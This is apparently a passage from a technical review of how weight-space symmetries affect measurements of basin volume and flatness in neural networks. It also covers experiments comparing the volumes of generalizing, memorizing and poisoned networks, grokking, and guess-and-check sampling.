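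A batch normalization layer divides its inputs by their standard deviation, which cancels any change of scale. In practice it also adds a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, so the symmetry is exact only if that constant is zero. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, reduce the number of rescaling and permutation symmetries because the connected layers have to change together.

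An attention layer decides which tokens to combine by multiplying query vectors by key vectors. For any invertible matrix g, one can replace the query matrix W_Q with W_Q g⁻¹ and the key matrix W_K with W_K gᵀ:

(W_Q g⁻¹)(W_K gᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q g⁻¹ g W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

If queries and keys have 64 dimensions, g has 64² = 4,096 free entries. The matrices that produce and combine the layer's values have the same freedom, which adds another 4,096 per head. A model with 12 layers and 12 such attention heads per layer therefore has about 1.18 million redundant dimensions. *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (2026) reports a similar count, over 1.1 million, for a Transformer with 110 million parameters.

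Rotary position encodings rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on a token's position, so g must be compatible with all the rotations. In standard versions, this typically leaves only 64 of the 4,096 dimensions of the query–key symmetry. Sinusoidal encodings keep the full symmetry, according to *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026).

### A curve of minima with infinite area

The smallest network with a rescaling symmetry multiplies its input by two weights, x and y. If the correct product is 1, its squared error is twice the loss ½(uv − 1)² from earlier sections:

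L(x, y) = (xy − 1)²

Multiplying x by any nonzero c and dividing y by c changes nothing, so each orbit is a hyperbola. At a threshold of 0.01, the loss is low wherever xy is between 0.9 and 1.1. At a given x this strip is 0.2/x wide, so its area from x = 1 to x = X is

∫₁^X (0.2/x) dx = 0.2 ln X

The area is 0.46 at X = 10 and 2.76 at X = 1,000,000. It grows slowly but without limit.

Dinh and colleagues prove the general result for ReLU networks similarly. They put a small box around the minimum, inside the low-loss region, and rescale it far enough that its image doesn't overlap the original. In the example, a box with sides of 0.08 around (1, 1) fits, and multiplying x by 2.17 moves it clear of the original. If both layers have the same number of weights, repeating this gives infinitely many separate boxes of equal volume, all in one connected region. If the layers differ in size, rescaling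 can make the volume of a single box arbitrarily large. Every minimum is therefore infinitely flat by this measure, so the measure is useless for comparing minima.

The star domain around any one minimum is finite. Straight lines from (1, 1) stay in the strip only as far as about (2.04, 0.44) on one side and (0.44, 2.04) on the other, and the star domain's area is about 0.24. Multiplying x by 100 and dividing y by 100 keeps straight lines straight and preserves area. The star domain around (100, 0.01) therefore has the same area, although it runs from x = 44 to x = 204 and is only 0.002 wide at the anchor.

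The random-direction estimator can give different volumes for two copies of the same network even when their true volumes are equal. A typical direction gives an area of 0.03 at (1, 1) and 0.000006 at (100, 0.01), although the true areas are the same. The first estimate is too low by a factor of about 8 and the second by about 40,000.

In ReLU networks, the volume changes if the two layers differ in size, as the earlier two-layer calculation showed. In standard attention, the query and key matrices have the same shape, so any expansion of one exactly cancels the contraction of the other and the volume stays the same. The change of basis therefore produces infinitely many copies whose star domains have equal volume, as in the hyperbola example.

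### When the orbit is a straight line

The star domains above have finite volume only because the hyperbola bends. Some orbits are straight, and then even the star domain has infinite volume. For example, the softmax function, which turns a classifier's outputs into probabilities, depends only on the differences between the outputs. Adding the same vector to every class's weights therefore doesn't change the probabilities, however large the vector is. A classifier with 64 units in its last hidden layer has 65 free directions of this kind, 64 for the weights and one for the biases.

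The unused pixels that Scherlis and Belrose found in their images of handwritten digits have the same effect. In a network whose first hidden layer has 64 units, each unused pixel leaves 64 weights free to take any value. Zhao and colleagues would call this a data-dependent symmetry, because changing these weights preserves the output only on particular inputs. The volume would become finite in these directions if the measurement included images that use the pixels.

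Normalization layers make the volume grow much faster. Suppose a filter with 576 weights feeds a batch normalization layer, and all other weights are fixed. The loss depends only on the direction of the filter's weight vector, so the low-loss region is a cone. Its volume within distance R of the origin is proportional to R^576, so doubling R multiplies it by about 10^173.

Researchers can sometimes detect an infinite region because the volume estimate keeps rising as they add directions. For the infinitely long strip of width 2 from an earlier section, the median estimate from k random directions is about 4.4k, or 440 for 100 directions and 44,000 for 10,000.

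In high dimensions this warning sign can disappear. Consider the case of a 10,000-dimensional cylinder that is infinitely long along one axis and has radius 1 in all the others. Using 3,000 directions typically gives an estimate about three times the volume of the unit ball, and using a trillion gives only about six times. A stable estimate is therefore no evidence that a region's volume is finite. A rising estimate doesn't prove that the volume is infinite either, since the estimates for the finite 10,000-dimensional ellipsoid also rose.

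It is safer to look for free directions in the architecture and the data before sampling.

### How many copies there are

A layer with 64 hidden units has 64! ≈ 10^89 orderings, and each gives a copy of the network. With tanh units, sign flips multiply the number of copies by 2^64 ≈ 10^19. A layer with 512 units has about 10^1,166 orderings.

Reordering the units only relabels the coordinates, so every copy's region has the same Lebesgue volume. It also has the same probability under the initialization measure if all units in the layer start from the same distribution. *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Laurent, Aldea and Franchi, 2024) expresses this in Bayesian terms by describing the posterior, the distribution over parameter vectors given the data, as an equal mixture of permuted copies.

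If the 64! regions don't overlap, the function's total volume is 10^89 times the volume around one copy. This factor cancels when one compares two solutions from the same architecture, but only if both have the full number of copies. If k of the n units are identical, swapping them changes nothing, so there are only n!/k! distinct copies. (Laurent and colleagues print (n − k)!, which gives 1 instead of 3 for three units of which two are identical.)

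Exact duplicates are unlikely, but near-duplicates have a similar effect. If two units differ by less than the width of the low-loss region, the region around the network overlaps the region around the copy with those units swapped. Multiplying by 64! then counts some of the volume twice.

Dead units, which never affect the output, also reduce the number of distinct copies of the low-loss region. Suppose 32 of the 64 units are dead. Swapping two of them maps the region onto itself, so the number of distinct copies falls by a factor of 32! ≈ 10^35, to 64!/32! ≈ 10^54.

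The extra flat directions can easily outweigh this loss. If each dead unit has 784 incoming weights and a bias, the 32 dead units leave 25,120 parameters free to vary. Even if the region becomes only 1% wider in each of these directions, its volume grows by about 109 orders of magnitude. The error from ignoring the flat directions has no upper limit, whereas ignoring differences in the number of copies causes an error of at most 89 orders of magnitude for one layer of 64 units.

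Duplicate units create flat directions too. If two units have the same incoming weights, only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, so moving any amount of outgoing weight from one to the other leaves the function unchanged. *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (Dong and Cheng, 2026) treats vanishing and colliding units as singular points. At these points, unlike at regular points, some small weight changes that are not along the orbit also leave the function unchanged to first order.

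ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries that are neither rescalings nor permutations. For example, a single unit that computes ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x at both (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1), but no rescaling turns one point into the other. Zhao and colleagues report that, in their experiments, wide networks were less likely to have hidden symmetries and deep networks were more likely to have them.

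The count also depends on the region being measured. According to a theorem that Zhao and colleagues cite, adding one unit per layer to a tanh network of the minimum necessary size joins all its permuted copies into a single connected set. A connected low-loss region already contains every copy in that case, so multiplying its volume by the number of copies would overcount. Star domains remain local, but overlapping ones must still be counted only once.

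### Weight decay and the Gaussian measure

Adding weight decay to the loss removes the infinite tails. In the two-weight example,

(xy − 1)² + 0.0005(x² + y²)

can be below 0.01 only if x and y are both smaller than 4.5. This changes the question, however, because the region now leaves out networks that fit the data perfectly but have large weights. How many it leaves out depends on the strength of the penalty.

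Weight decay did not lead training to a standard copy of the network in an experiment by Laurent and colleagues. They prove that, for fully connected ReLU networks, a unique rescaling minimizes the sum of squared weights. But when they trained OptuNet, a 392-parameter network, on handwritten digits with weight decay, the trained networks never reached their minimum.

This is probably because the pull toward the minimum is too weak. In one test, the gradient's component in that direction averaged 0.002, while the length of the whole gradient averaged 1.302. The noise in SGD easily overwhelms such a small pull.

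Batch normalization lets some weights shrink toward zero without changing the function, so there may be no minimum. For ResNet-18, an image network with 7,680 independent rescalings, the solver took about ten minutes and returned networks with far smaller weights than the trained ones.

The Gaussian initialization measure makes every volume finite without changing the loss. With a standard deviation of 1 for both weights, the whole infinite strip around xy = 1 has a probability of about 2.7%, counting both branches of the hyperbola. But Scherlis and Belrose's method measures the region around only one copy, which may be improbable.

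In the earlier two-layer ReLU example, the probability is highest when the weights in each layer have the same typical size as at initialization. Multiplying the first layer by 1.01 and dividing the second by 1.01 makes the region about 2,000 times less probable. Training doesn't settle on the most probable copy, so an estimate around the trained weights can be far below the probability of drawing the function.

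Researchers could correct for this by moving to the most probable copy before measuring. If the region is small, the logarithm of its probability is a concave function of the logarithms of the scaling factors, so a standard solver could find this copy, much as Laurent and colleagues found the lightest one. The most probable copy generally differs from the lightest because its probability also depends on how rescaling changes the region's volume.

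### Treating each orbit as one point

A more thorough approach is to measure volume in the quotient space, in which each orbit is a single point. The two-weight example has a simple quotient space, because the product p = xy identifies the orbit. Dong and Cheng describe a larger case, a network whose hidden units square their inputs:

f(x) = Σ a_i (w_i · x)²

The function depends only on the symmetric matrix Q = Σ a_i w_i w_iᵀ. With 100 hidden units and ten inputs, the network has 1,100 parameters, but Q has only 55 independent entries.

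Real networks rarely have such a convenient description. The quotient is a smooth manifold if the symmetries act freely and properly. "Freely" means that no symmetry except the identity leaves a parameter vector fixed, and "properly" rules out orbits that accumulate on themselves. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (Wang and Wang, 2026) shows that both conditions hold for Transformers at generic parameter settings. Networks with duplicate units are among the exceptions.

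Even a smooth quotient space has no natural volume. One can't be derived from ordinary area, because every interval of p corresponds to a strip of infinite area. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) has to specify a metric on the quotient before defining flatness there, and the choice of metric affects the result.

Suppose the loss of the two-weight network is low where the product p is within 10% of 1 and also where it is within 10% of 100. One could represent each orbit by a single copy, such as the one with x = 1 or the one with x = y > 0, and measure the length of the line these copies form. One could also measure length in ln p, or use the probability of drawing any copy from a standard Gaussian.

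| Measure | Product near 1 | Product near 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, using the copy with x = 1 | 0.20 | 20 |
| Length, using the copy with x = y > 0 | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| Length in ln p | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Gaussian probability | 0.027 | 3 × 10⁻⁴¹ |

The second region is 100 times as large by the first measure, the same size by the third, and almost 39 orders of magnitude smaller by the fourth. All four measures treat equivalent networks identically, so symmetry gives no reason to prefer one. For the volume hypothesis, the Gaussian is again the best choice. It already includes every copy, so researchers don't need to count the copies separately.

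Most work on quotient spaces measures sharpness instead of volume. Miyagawa uses the trace of the Hessian on the quotient and proves that it is at most 2B/η at any perfect fit where SGD is stable, where B is the batch size and η is the step size. In a test on a network with ten hidden units, all 11 stable combinations of batch size and step size satisfied the bound. But the trace is a poor guide to volume even after the symmetry directions are removed.

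da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, test whether attention's symmetries explain why sharpness has predicted generalization poorly in Transformers. They perturb the weights along geodesics, the shortest paths in the quotient space, and record how far the loss rises. This measure correlated with generalization more strongly than any earlier one they knew of, for both vision and language models. Using only a first-order approximation to the geodesics gave back existing measures of sharpness, which correlated less well. Accounting for symmetry therefore seems to matter for real networks as well as in constructed counterexamples.

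### Removing symmetries before comparing networks

A researcher who only wants to compare trained networks can convert each to a standard form first. Pittorino, Ferraro and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Networks on Toroids*, do this in two steps:

1. Starting from the first layer, divide each hidden unit's incoming weights by their norm and multiply its outgoing weights by the same number. Rescale the last layer as a whole, which doesn't change the predicted class.
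2. Reorder the second network's units, layer by layer, to make them as similar as possible to the first network's.

They compared three kinds of solutions that fit the training data: ordinary SGD solutions, flatter ones from an algorithm designed to find them, and sharp ones from a deliberately bad starting point. Flatter solutions generalized better and were closer together, with lower barriers on the geodesics between them. These patterns were visible and stable only after the researchers removed the symmetries.

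The results support a link between flatness and generalization that rescaling alone cannot explain, but the standard form is only approximate. It ignores biases and batch normalization parameters when comparing networks, and matching one layer at a time doesn't guarantee the best overall match. Pittorino and colleagues note that other normalizations would be reasonable. Pal and Rai's results showed that the choice of normalization alone can change a volume by thousands of orders of magnitude.

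Laurent and colleagues sort the units by one of their weights instead of matching pairs of networks. This gives every network its own standard form, but a tiny change in the weights can reverse the order of two units. They used the method to test how well several approximations reproduce the distribution of independently trained networks. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs, they compared four approximations that each describe the region around a single solution. The Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature at the solution, was the closest of the four to that distribution before they removed the symmetries and the furthest from it afterwards.

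They also looked for independently trained networks that computed nearly the same function. Among 1,000 ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100, disagreement between pairs hardly varied, and they found no sign of such near-identical networks. With OptuNet, some pairs were much more alike than average. For large networks, then, permutations and rescalings account for only part of the variety of solutions, because separate training runs usually produce different functions rather than copies of the same one.

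## Measured volumes of generalizing and memorizing solutions

Three groups of researchers have estimated the volumes around networks that fit the same training data, to see whether the networks that generalize better lie in larger regions. All three used random directions, so each estimate is in practice a lower bound.

### Networks trained to fail

Ordinary training hardly ever produces a network that fits its training data and generalizes badly, so researchers have to make one on purpose. Wu and colleagues did this in 2017 by adding mislabelled examples. Huang and colleagues changed the loss instead:

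L(θ) = −((1 − β)/m) Σ log p_θ(x, y) − (β/m_p) Σ log[1 − p_θ(x, y)]

The first sum is the usual loss over the m training examples. The second is over m_p "poison" examples from the same source, and it is low when the network misclassifies them. If the network gives the correct class of a poison example a probability of 0.9, that example's term is 2.3, compared with 0.105 at a probability of 0.1. The poison factor β is the share of poison examples in each training batch. Huang and colleagues varied β to produce networks with a range of test accuracies.

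Bad solutions were easy to find. Huang and colleagues saved the weights after every tenth pass through the data during a normal training run on the swiss roll, then started poisoned training from each saved point. This led to nearby networks with almost perfect training accuracy but test accuracy below 53%, compared with 98.5% at the end of the normal run and 50% for guessing. They showed the solutions on a two-dimensional map that distorts distances, so "nearby" is only approximate. But the experiment makes it unlikely that training avoids bad solutions merely because they are far away.

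The volume comparison used a six-layer network trained on the swiss roll and a ResNet-18 trained on the house numbers in SVHN. The normal SVHN network classified 97.1% of the test images correctly and the poisoned one 28.2%. Both fitted all the training images and had the same architecture, starting weights and settings, apart from the poison factor. For the swiss roll, Huang (2019), in *Research Series*, gives an example with test accuracies of 100% and 7%. Random guessing between the two classes would average 50%, so the second network had learned to misclassify test points.

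Volume fell along with test accuracy on both tasks. On SVHN, the regions around the good networks were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than those around the bad ones. The difference in width is much less dramatic. Huang and colleagues give a count of 269,722 parameters for the ResNet-18 they trained on CIFAR-10. If the SVHN network was the same size, the ratio of the radii is

10^(10,000/269,722) ≈ 1.089

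so the good regions were at least 9% wider. A standard ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, and for a network of that size the same gap in volume would need a difference in width of only 0.2%.

They explain the link by the margin, the distance from the training points to the network's boundary between classes. The poisoned networks had boundaries that left many training points on small islands or at the tips of narrow peninsulas. A slight change in the weights moves the boundary and leaves these points on the wrong side.

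If this is right, training should fail on a problem whose correct solution has a narrow margin. Huang and colleagues tested this with red and blue points arranged in rings. When the gap between the inner rings was wide, the network learned the natural circular boundary. When they narrowed the gap, it learned irregular boundaries that picked out the red points and kept away from the more numerous blue ones. They didn't measure volumes in this test, but the result suggests that the solution that generalizes best sometimes has a small volume.

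### Volume during training

Scherlis and Belrose repeated the poisoning experiment on a larger network, a ConvNeXt Atto with 3.4 million parameters trained on CIFAR-10. They measured the KL neighbourhood, weighted by the initialization measure. Before running the experiments, they predicted that among trained networks with low training loss, those that generalize better would have larger neighbourhoods.

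The fully trained networks matched the prediction, both with and without a preconditioner. The ranking was also the same whether Scherlis and Belrose compared outputs on held-out images or on the correctly labelled training images. The result on the training images is more striking because the two networks behave almost identically on them, so their accuracy there would not reveal the difference that the measurement detected. However, the comparison appears to use one network of each kind, so it is unclear how much the gap would vary between training runs.

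The poisoned network had the larger volume for much of the training run, until about step 30,000, and the smaller volume afterwards. The order changed when the losses on the validation images and the poison images began to diverge strongly. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the poison at first just slows learning, since the poisoned network initially had a higher loss on all the data. A network that has learned less has lost less volume. Later, the poisoned network starts to memorize the poison examples, and its volume drops below that of the normal network.

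Volume generally falls as a network learns. In the language model Pythia 31M, it dropped rapidly at the start of training and then declined smoothly and roughly exponentially. The largest volumes in these experiments therefore belong to networks that have barely been trained and perform poorly on new data. Comparing volumes to predict generalization makes sense only for networks that fit the training data about equally well.

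Part of the decline may come from growing weights. If the ConvNeXt's weights became 1% larger than at initialization, the Gaussian density would fall by nearly 15,000 orders of magnitude. Scherlis and Belrose don't separate this effect from the change in the neighbourhood's size.

### Correct data shrinks the region too

A poisoned network has learned wrong labels and has had to fit more examples than a normal network. Fan and colleagues separated these two differences by also adding examples with correct labels.

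Fan and colleagues first confirmed the poisoning result on MNIST, starting from 6,000 correctly labelled images, and on CIFAR-10, starting from 5,000. Adding wrongly labelled images amounting to about 3% of the training set was enough to noticeably reduce the volume. A few CIFAR-10 networks with little poison were exceptions, which they attribute to the low test accuracy on that task and to numerical error.

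Then they trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 correctly labelled MNIST images and measured each network's volume using the loss on the same 60 images. All the networks fitted these 60 images, so each counts as a solution to the 60-image problem. The networks trained on just the 60 images had the largest volumes and a test accuracy of 67.5%. Those trained on all 60,000 had far smaller volumes and a test accuracy of 97.7%.

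Here the better networks have the smaller regions, the reverse of the poisoning result. The longest, average and shortest radii all gave the same order at every loss threshold tested, so the result doesn't depend on a few unusual directions. The results on CIFAR-10 followed the same pattern.

Fan and colleagues conclude that training does tend to find large regions, but that large regions don't always generalize well.

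On this account, more data helps by eliminating the large regions. When Fan and colleagues added images that a network had not been trained on, its volume shrank quickly, and often its loss rose above the threshold, leaving no region. A network trained on a larger dataset then had the largest remaining region, though that region had been comparatively small before. At each dataset size they tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks trained on exactly that much data had larger volumes than those trained on more.

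Some shrinkage with more data is unsurprising. If the loss were a sum over examples, a new example could only shrink the region, because no example has a negative loss. Fan and colleagues used the average loss, which allows growth. They made volumes grow by adding images in a way that made some classes much more common than others, but otherwise volumes almost always fell.

Fan and colleagues compared the two sets of experiments and found that a small amount of poisoned data, which has wrong labels, shrank the region much more than the same amount of correctly labeled data. This comparison is better evidence about memorization than the poisoning experiments alone, because it holds the number of added examples roughly constant.

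### A power law in the number of examples

When Fan and colleagues measured each network on its own training set, the longest radius followed an approximate power law,

r_max ∝ D^α

where D is the number of training examples. With the exponent for their main MNIST network, −0.1835, ten times as much data makes the radius about 34% shorter. The law held across the three orders of magnitude they tested.

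| Data and network | Exponent α | Test accuracy, all data | Test accuracy, 0.1% of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | −0.1835 | 97.7% | 67.5% |
| Same, loss threshold 0.01 instead of 0.1 | −0.2647 | 97.7% | 67.5% |
| Same, trained for 5,000 epochs | −0.2116 | 97.6% | 66.8% |
| Same, trained with SGD | −0.1447 | 97.9% | 68.1% |
| MNIST, convolutional | −0.0853 | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | −0.3394 | 52.8% | 19.7% |
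| CIFAR-10, convolutional | −0.2339 | 75.5% | 23.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | −0.3747 | 88.2% | 63.9% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The paper also lists SVHN, but its exponent and accuracies are identical to those for Fashion-MNIST, which looks like a copying error.

Fan and colleagues notice that methods with better accuracy tend to have exponents closer to zero. The convolutional networks fit this pattern, but the data and architecture alone don't determine the exponent, since lowering the loss threshold changed it from −0.18 to −0.26 for the same networks.

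If every network had a training loss of zero and the loss around it were quadratic, a threshold ten times lower would shorten every radius by the same factor, √10, and leave the exponent unchanged. One possible reason for the steeper law is that networks trained on more data end with a slightly higher loss. In a quadratic region, a leftover loss of 0.005 would shorten the radius by about 2.5% at a threshold of 0.1 and by 29% at a threshold of 0.01. For the MNIST network, with about 235,000 parameters, this would reduce the volume by roughly 2,600 orders of magnitude at the higher threshold and 35,000 at the lower one. The other possibility is that the loss isn't quadratic over these distances, which earlier evidence also suggests. The measurements follow a power law, but it would be premature to treat it as a law about basins.

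### Where the pattern breaks

On the swiss roll and in arithmetic modulo 97, the small datasets behaved like MNIST, but the larger ones did not. With enough training examples, the solution that training found sometimes had a smaller volume than solutions from even larger datasets. In these cases the better network had the larger volume, but training had not found it.

Fan and colleagues argue that this needn't contradict the volume hypothesis. If there are many small regions with similar accuracy, they could together occupy more volume than a few large ones, and training would usually end in one of the small ones. They also note that volumes varied about as much between random seeds as between dataset sizes, so the differences may not mean much. Both points are reasonable, but if a small region can always be one of many, measuring individual regions cannot refute the hypothesis. Testing this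 explanation requires an estimate of the total volume.

The relationship also changes when the amount of data is fixed and the training method varies. Sharpness-aware minimization lowers the highest loss within a small distance of the current weights. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, it found larger regions than the optimizer AdamW, with modest gains in test accuracy. Smaller batches also gave larger volumes and better accuracy on MNIST. Among 50 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the link between volume and accuracy was noisy and depended on the task and the dataset size.

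Volume and accuracy can therefore rise together when networks are trained on the same data, but can move in opposite directions when the amount of training data differs. A study that varies only the optimizer would not show the second pattern.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network fits its training data early but does poorly on new data until much later in training, when its test accuracy rises sharply. The usual examples are small arithmetic tasks. Grokking is useful for volume measurements because the same network first memorizes and later generalizes, with the training set unchanged.

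Fan and colleagues trained a simple fully connected network on about a third of the examples in arithmetic modulo 97. Between 500 and 5,000 epochs, the training loss barely changed, but test accuracy rose sharply and the volume shrank considerably. One might expect the volume to grow instead if training wandered at random among many small memorizing regions until it found a rare large region that generalizes.

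The volume declined steadily, starting well before test accuracy improved, so it did not indicate when generalization would start. Fan and colleagues saw the same decline when they trained on 31% and 30% of the examples, where generalization took longer. As a control, they also trained MNIST networks for many more epochs. The volume changed only slightly and test accuracy hardly changed, so long training shrinks the region less on some tasks than on others.

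*Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) suggests why the generalizing solution might have the smaller volume. It proposes that generalizing solutions to arithmetic tasks depend on precise interference patterns, which small changes to the weights destroy, while memorization works like a lookup table and can be done in a vast number of ways, so it occupies a broad, flat region. This is an interpretation, not a measurement of volume. The number of ways to memorize also affects the total volume of all memorizing solutions, whereas Fan and colleagues measured the volume around one solution at a time.

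Fan and colleagues emphasize that the final network is still simple in another sense, because it uses the cyclic structure of the problem. They cite compression experiments in which a network's complexity falls during grokking. Complexity can fall even while volume shrinks. A large region guarantees a short description of the weights, but a network in a small region may have a short description of another kind, such as a formula, so a small volume does not imply that the network is complex.

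### Curvature measurements disagree

Studies of curvature during grokking have reached conflicting conclusions. Han, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not*, trained a two-layer Transformer on modular arithmetic and tracked its relative flatness. This measure combines the last layer's curvature with the size of its weights, and a low value means a flat solution. The measure stayed high while the network memorized and fell sharply around the time generalization began. Pushing networks away from flat solutions delayed generalization, including in image networks trained on CIFAR-10. They conclude that relative flatness is potentially necessary for generalization.

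Harwani (2026) challenges this conclusion in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?* He trained one- and two-layer Transformers to add numbers modulo 97 or 113. None of the 180 runs that used SAM without weight decay generalized, even though they generally had the lowest curvature. Of the 200 runs that used weight decay, with or without SAM, 99% generalized. Adding SAM to weight decay reduced the number of epochs needed to generalize by up to a factor of four. Seeking flat regions therefore seems to speed up generalization without being enough to cause it.

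The two studies disagree partly because they measure different things. Harwani reports several measures for the same networks. These are the averages for the one-layer Transformer and addition modulo 113:

| Measure (lower means flatter) | Memorizing, no regularization | Generalizing, weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Hessian eigenvalue | 0.0021 | 0.055 |
| Largest eigenvalue divided by squared weight norm | 4.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ |
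| Relative flatness | 48 | 9.2 |

The generalizing networks are about 26 times sharper than the memorizing ones when measured by the largest eigenvalue, but about five times flatter when measured by relative flatness. These averages are uncertain because the standard deviations are nearly as large as the means, but the same reversal appears for addition modulo 97. Harwani objects that the version of relative flatness used for networks like these changes with the scale of the last layer and with the network's confidence, even if the predicted classes stay the same.

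His two-layer results are harder to interpret. With weight decay alone, all five runs on addition modulo 113 passed 99% validation accuracy at some point, but their final accuracy averaged only 87.6%, and their largest eigenvalue averaged about 59,000. Some of these networks had evidently become unstable by the time Harwani measured them, so the eigenvalue average doesn't reflect the curvature of a good solution. With weight decay and a suitable amount of SAM, the largest eigenvalue averaged 1.5 for generalizing networks, compared with 7.0 for the unregularized memorizing ones.

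None of these measures is a volume, and an example from Harwani's paper shows why that matters. Each input is a list of d numbers, all 1 or −1, and the correct output is the product of the first two. A memorizing network has one hidden unit for each training example, while a generalizing network needs only one for each combination of the first two numbers. Harwani proves that the Hessians of the two solutions have the same trace, although the memorizing network has much larger weights if there are enough training examples. With d = 20, 1,000 random training examples and his scale parameter set to 1, both traces are 22, but the squared weight norm is 382,000 for the memorizing network and 16 for the generalizing one.

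The memorizing solution has 1,000 nonzero eigenvalues of 0.022 each. The generalizing solution has at most 76, of which four are about 1 and the others about 0.25. The generalizing solution's largest eigenvalue is about 45 times as large, which makes it look sharper. But if both networks have the same number of units and the unneeded ones are inactive, it also has at least 924 more flat directions, so its region is larger at a low enough loss threshold. The theorem therefore rules out using the trace to separate memorizing from generalizing solutions, but it doesn't rule out using volume.

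*Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (2023) had already proved a similar result for deeper networks. Under a condition on the training inputs, at least one of the flattest solutions memorizes each example with its own unit in every hidden layer.

### What else could produce the gaps

A difference in volume may have nothing to do with generalization. The SVHN result is especially vulnerable because a 9% difference in width is enough to produce it. Huang and colleagues matched the networks by training accuracy, which doesn't ensure that they had the same training loss. In a quadratic region with a cutoff of 0.1, a leftover loss of 0.016 in the poisoned network and none in the normal one would make the poisoned region 8% narrower, enough to account for the entire gap. Such a leftover is plausible because the poisoned loss gives the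 training examples less weight. Huang and colleagues did find the same relationship at several cutoffs, which lessens the concern because a leftover loss matters less when the cutoff is high. The KL neighbourhood avoids the problem because the divergence is always zero at the anchor.

The size of the weights could have a similar effect. In a ResNet, most weights feed normalization layers, so making them all 9% larger would widen the region by about 9% in most directions without changing the outputs. Huang and colleagues describe normalizing the filters for their loss plots but don't mention it for the volumes. Fan and colleagues did normalize, and without that step their MNIST trend was weaker but still present. They report no such check for grokking, where it would be particularly useful because the weights can change a lot during long training. Scherlis and Belrose's Gaussian measure depends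 directly on weight size, so their poisoned network could have the smaller volume partly because its weights are larger.

A third possibility is that the estimator misses more of one region than of the other. Only Scherlis and Belrose tested this. They added a preconditioner, and the poisoned network still had the smaller volume. Their test also addressed the problem that, without the preconditioner, a single extreme direction had determined the estimate for the normal network. Fan and colleagues repeated their estimate with 50 directions instead of 500, but this checks only for random scatter, because both sets of directions would miss the same rare long axes. Their histograms of radii do rule out a single extreme direction as the cause of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results.

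The choice of threshold seems to matter less for the main comparisons. Fan and colleagues found the same trends at thresholds ten times lower, and Scherlis and Belrose got similar results for the ConvNeXt at KL thresholds from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² nats. The swiss roll is the exception, because a different threshold can change which region appears larger.

These objections weaken the poisoning result least. Three groups found it on several datasets, using both loss and KL neighbourhoods, with and without preconditioning. Networks trained to generalize badly tolerate only smaller random changes to their weights, and their true volumes are probably smaller too, though this is not established. For image data, the evidence that more correct examples lead to narrower regions is about as strong in terms of typical radius, but it lacks a test with a preconditioner. The grokking result is more tentative because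 it comes from one kind of small network and one way of scaling the directions.

Networks in larger basins do not always generalize better. Rescaling a ReLU network's weights can greatly change its volume without changing its test accuracy. The 60-image experiment is a more serious counterexample because it involves networks that ordinary training produces. It is still plausible that, among networks trained on the same data to a similarly low loss, those with larger volumes tend to generalize better, especially when compared with networks that have memorized wrong labels.

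## Total volume of good and bad solutions

The measurements in the previous section give the volume around one trained network at a time. They don't show how much of parameter space good and bad solutions fill in total, because a small basin may be one of very many. Pakman and colleagues define the volume hypothesis by this total, not by the size of individual basins.

### One region or all of them

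Suppose the solutions with a given test accuracy form N separate regions with an average volume of v. Their total volume is Nv, so

log(total volume) = log N + log v

If each memorizing region is 10^1,000 times as large as each generalizing region, but there are 10^1,500 times as many generalizing regions, the generalizing solutions fill 10^500 times as much space. Random directions and the Hessian only help to estimate log v, the log volume of a single region, not the number of regions.

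Nobody can count the regions of a real network, and the count may not be well defined, because low-loss paths join many solutions into one component. The density of states g(A, Q) avoids this problem. It is the volume of all parameter vectors that classify exactly A training examples correctly and have test accuracy Q. Defining it doesn't require an anchor or a neighbourhood, and it includes every reordered or rescaled copy of a network. It depends on the test set and, like any volume, on the measure.

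With D training examples, the interpolating solutions are those with A = D. A random one has test accuracy Q with probability

P(Q) = g(D, Q) / Σ g(D, Q′)

where the sum runs over all possible test accuracies. In the networks that Pakman and colleagues measured, g fell off so quickly on both sides of its peak that a random interpolating solution would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to the peak. The accuracy at the peak is therefore the one to compare with that of trained networks.

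Physicists call ln g the entropy. In this literature, a "high-entropy" network is one whose combination of training and test performance occupies a large volume of parameter space. The local entropy that Bae and Jeong measured instead describes the surroundings of a single solution.

### Guess and check on tiny training sets

The fraction of networks sampled by guess-and-check that fit all the training data estimates the total volume of interpolating solutions under the sampling distribution. The average test accuracy of those networks shows how well a typical solution generalizes.

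The computation required grows exponentially with the number of training examples. A function that assigns one of two labels at random fits 16 examples with a probability of about one in 65,000, and 32 examples with a probability of one in 4.3 billion. With 600 examples and ten classes, the probability is one in 10^600. Networks are not random functions, so their probabilities differ, but researchers can still use the method only on two-class problems with a few dozen examples.

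Chiang and colleagues reported that networks from guess and check were about as accurate on test data as those trained with SGD at the same normalized loss. They concluded that the architecture is the main source of generalization and that SGD's bias is secondary. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this agreement to SGD's starting weights. They produced 2,000 small convolutional networks with each method, all fitting the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When they drew every starting weight uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and colleagues had done, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and guess and check 82.8%. With the standard Kaiming initialization, which adjusts the scale of the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3%, while the accuracy of guess and check hardly changed.

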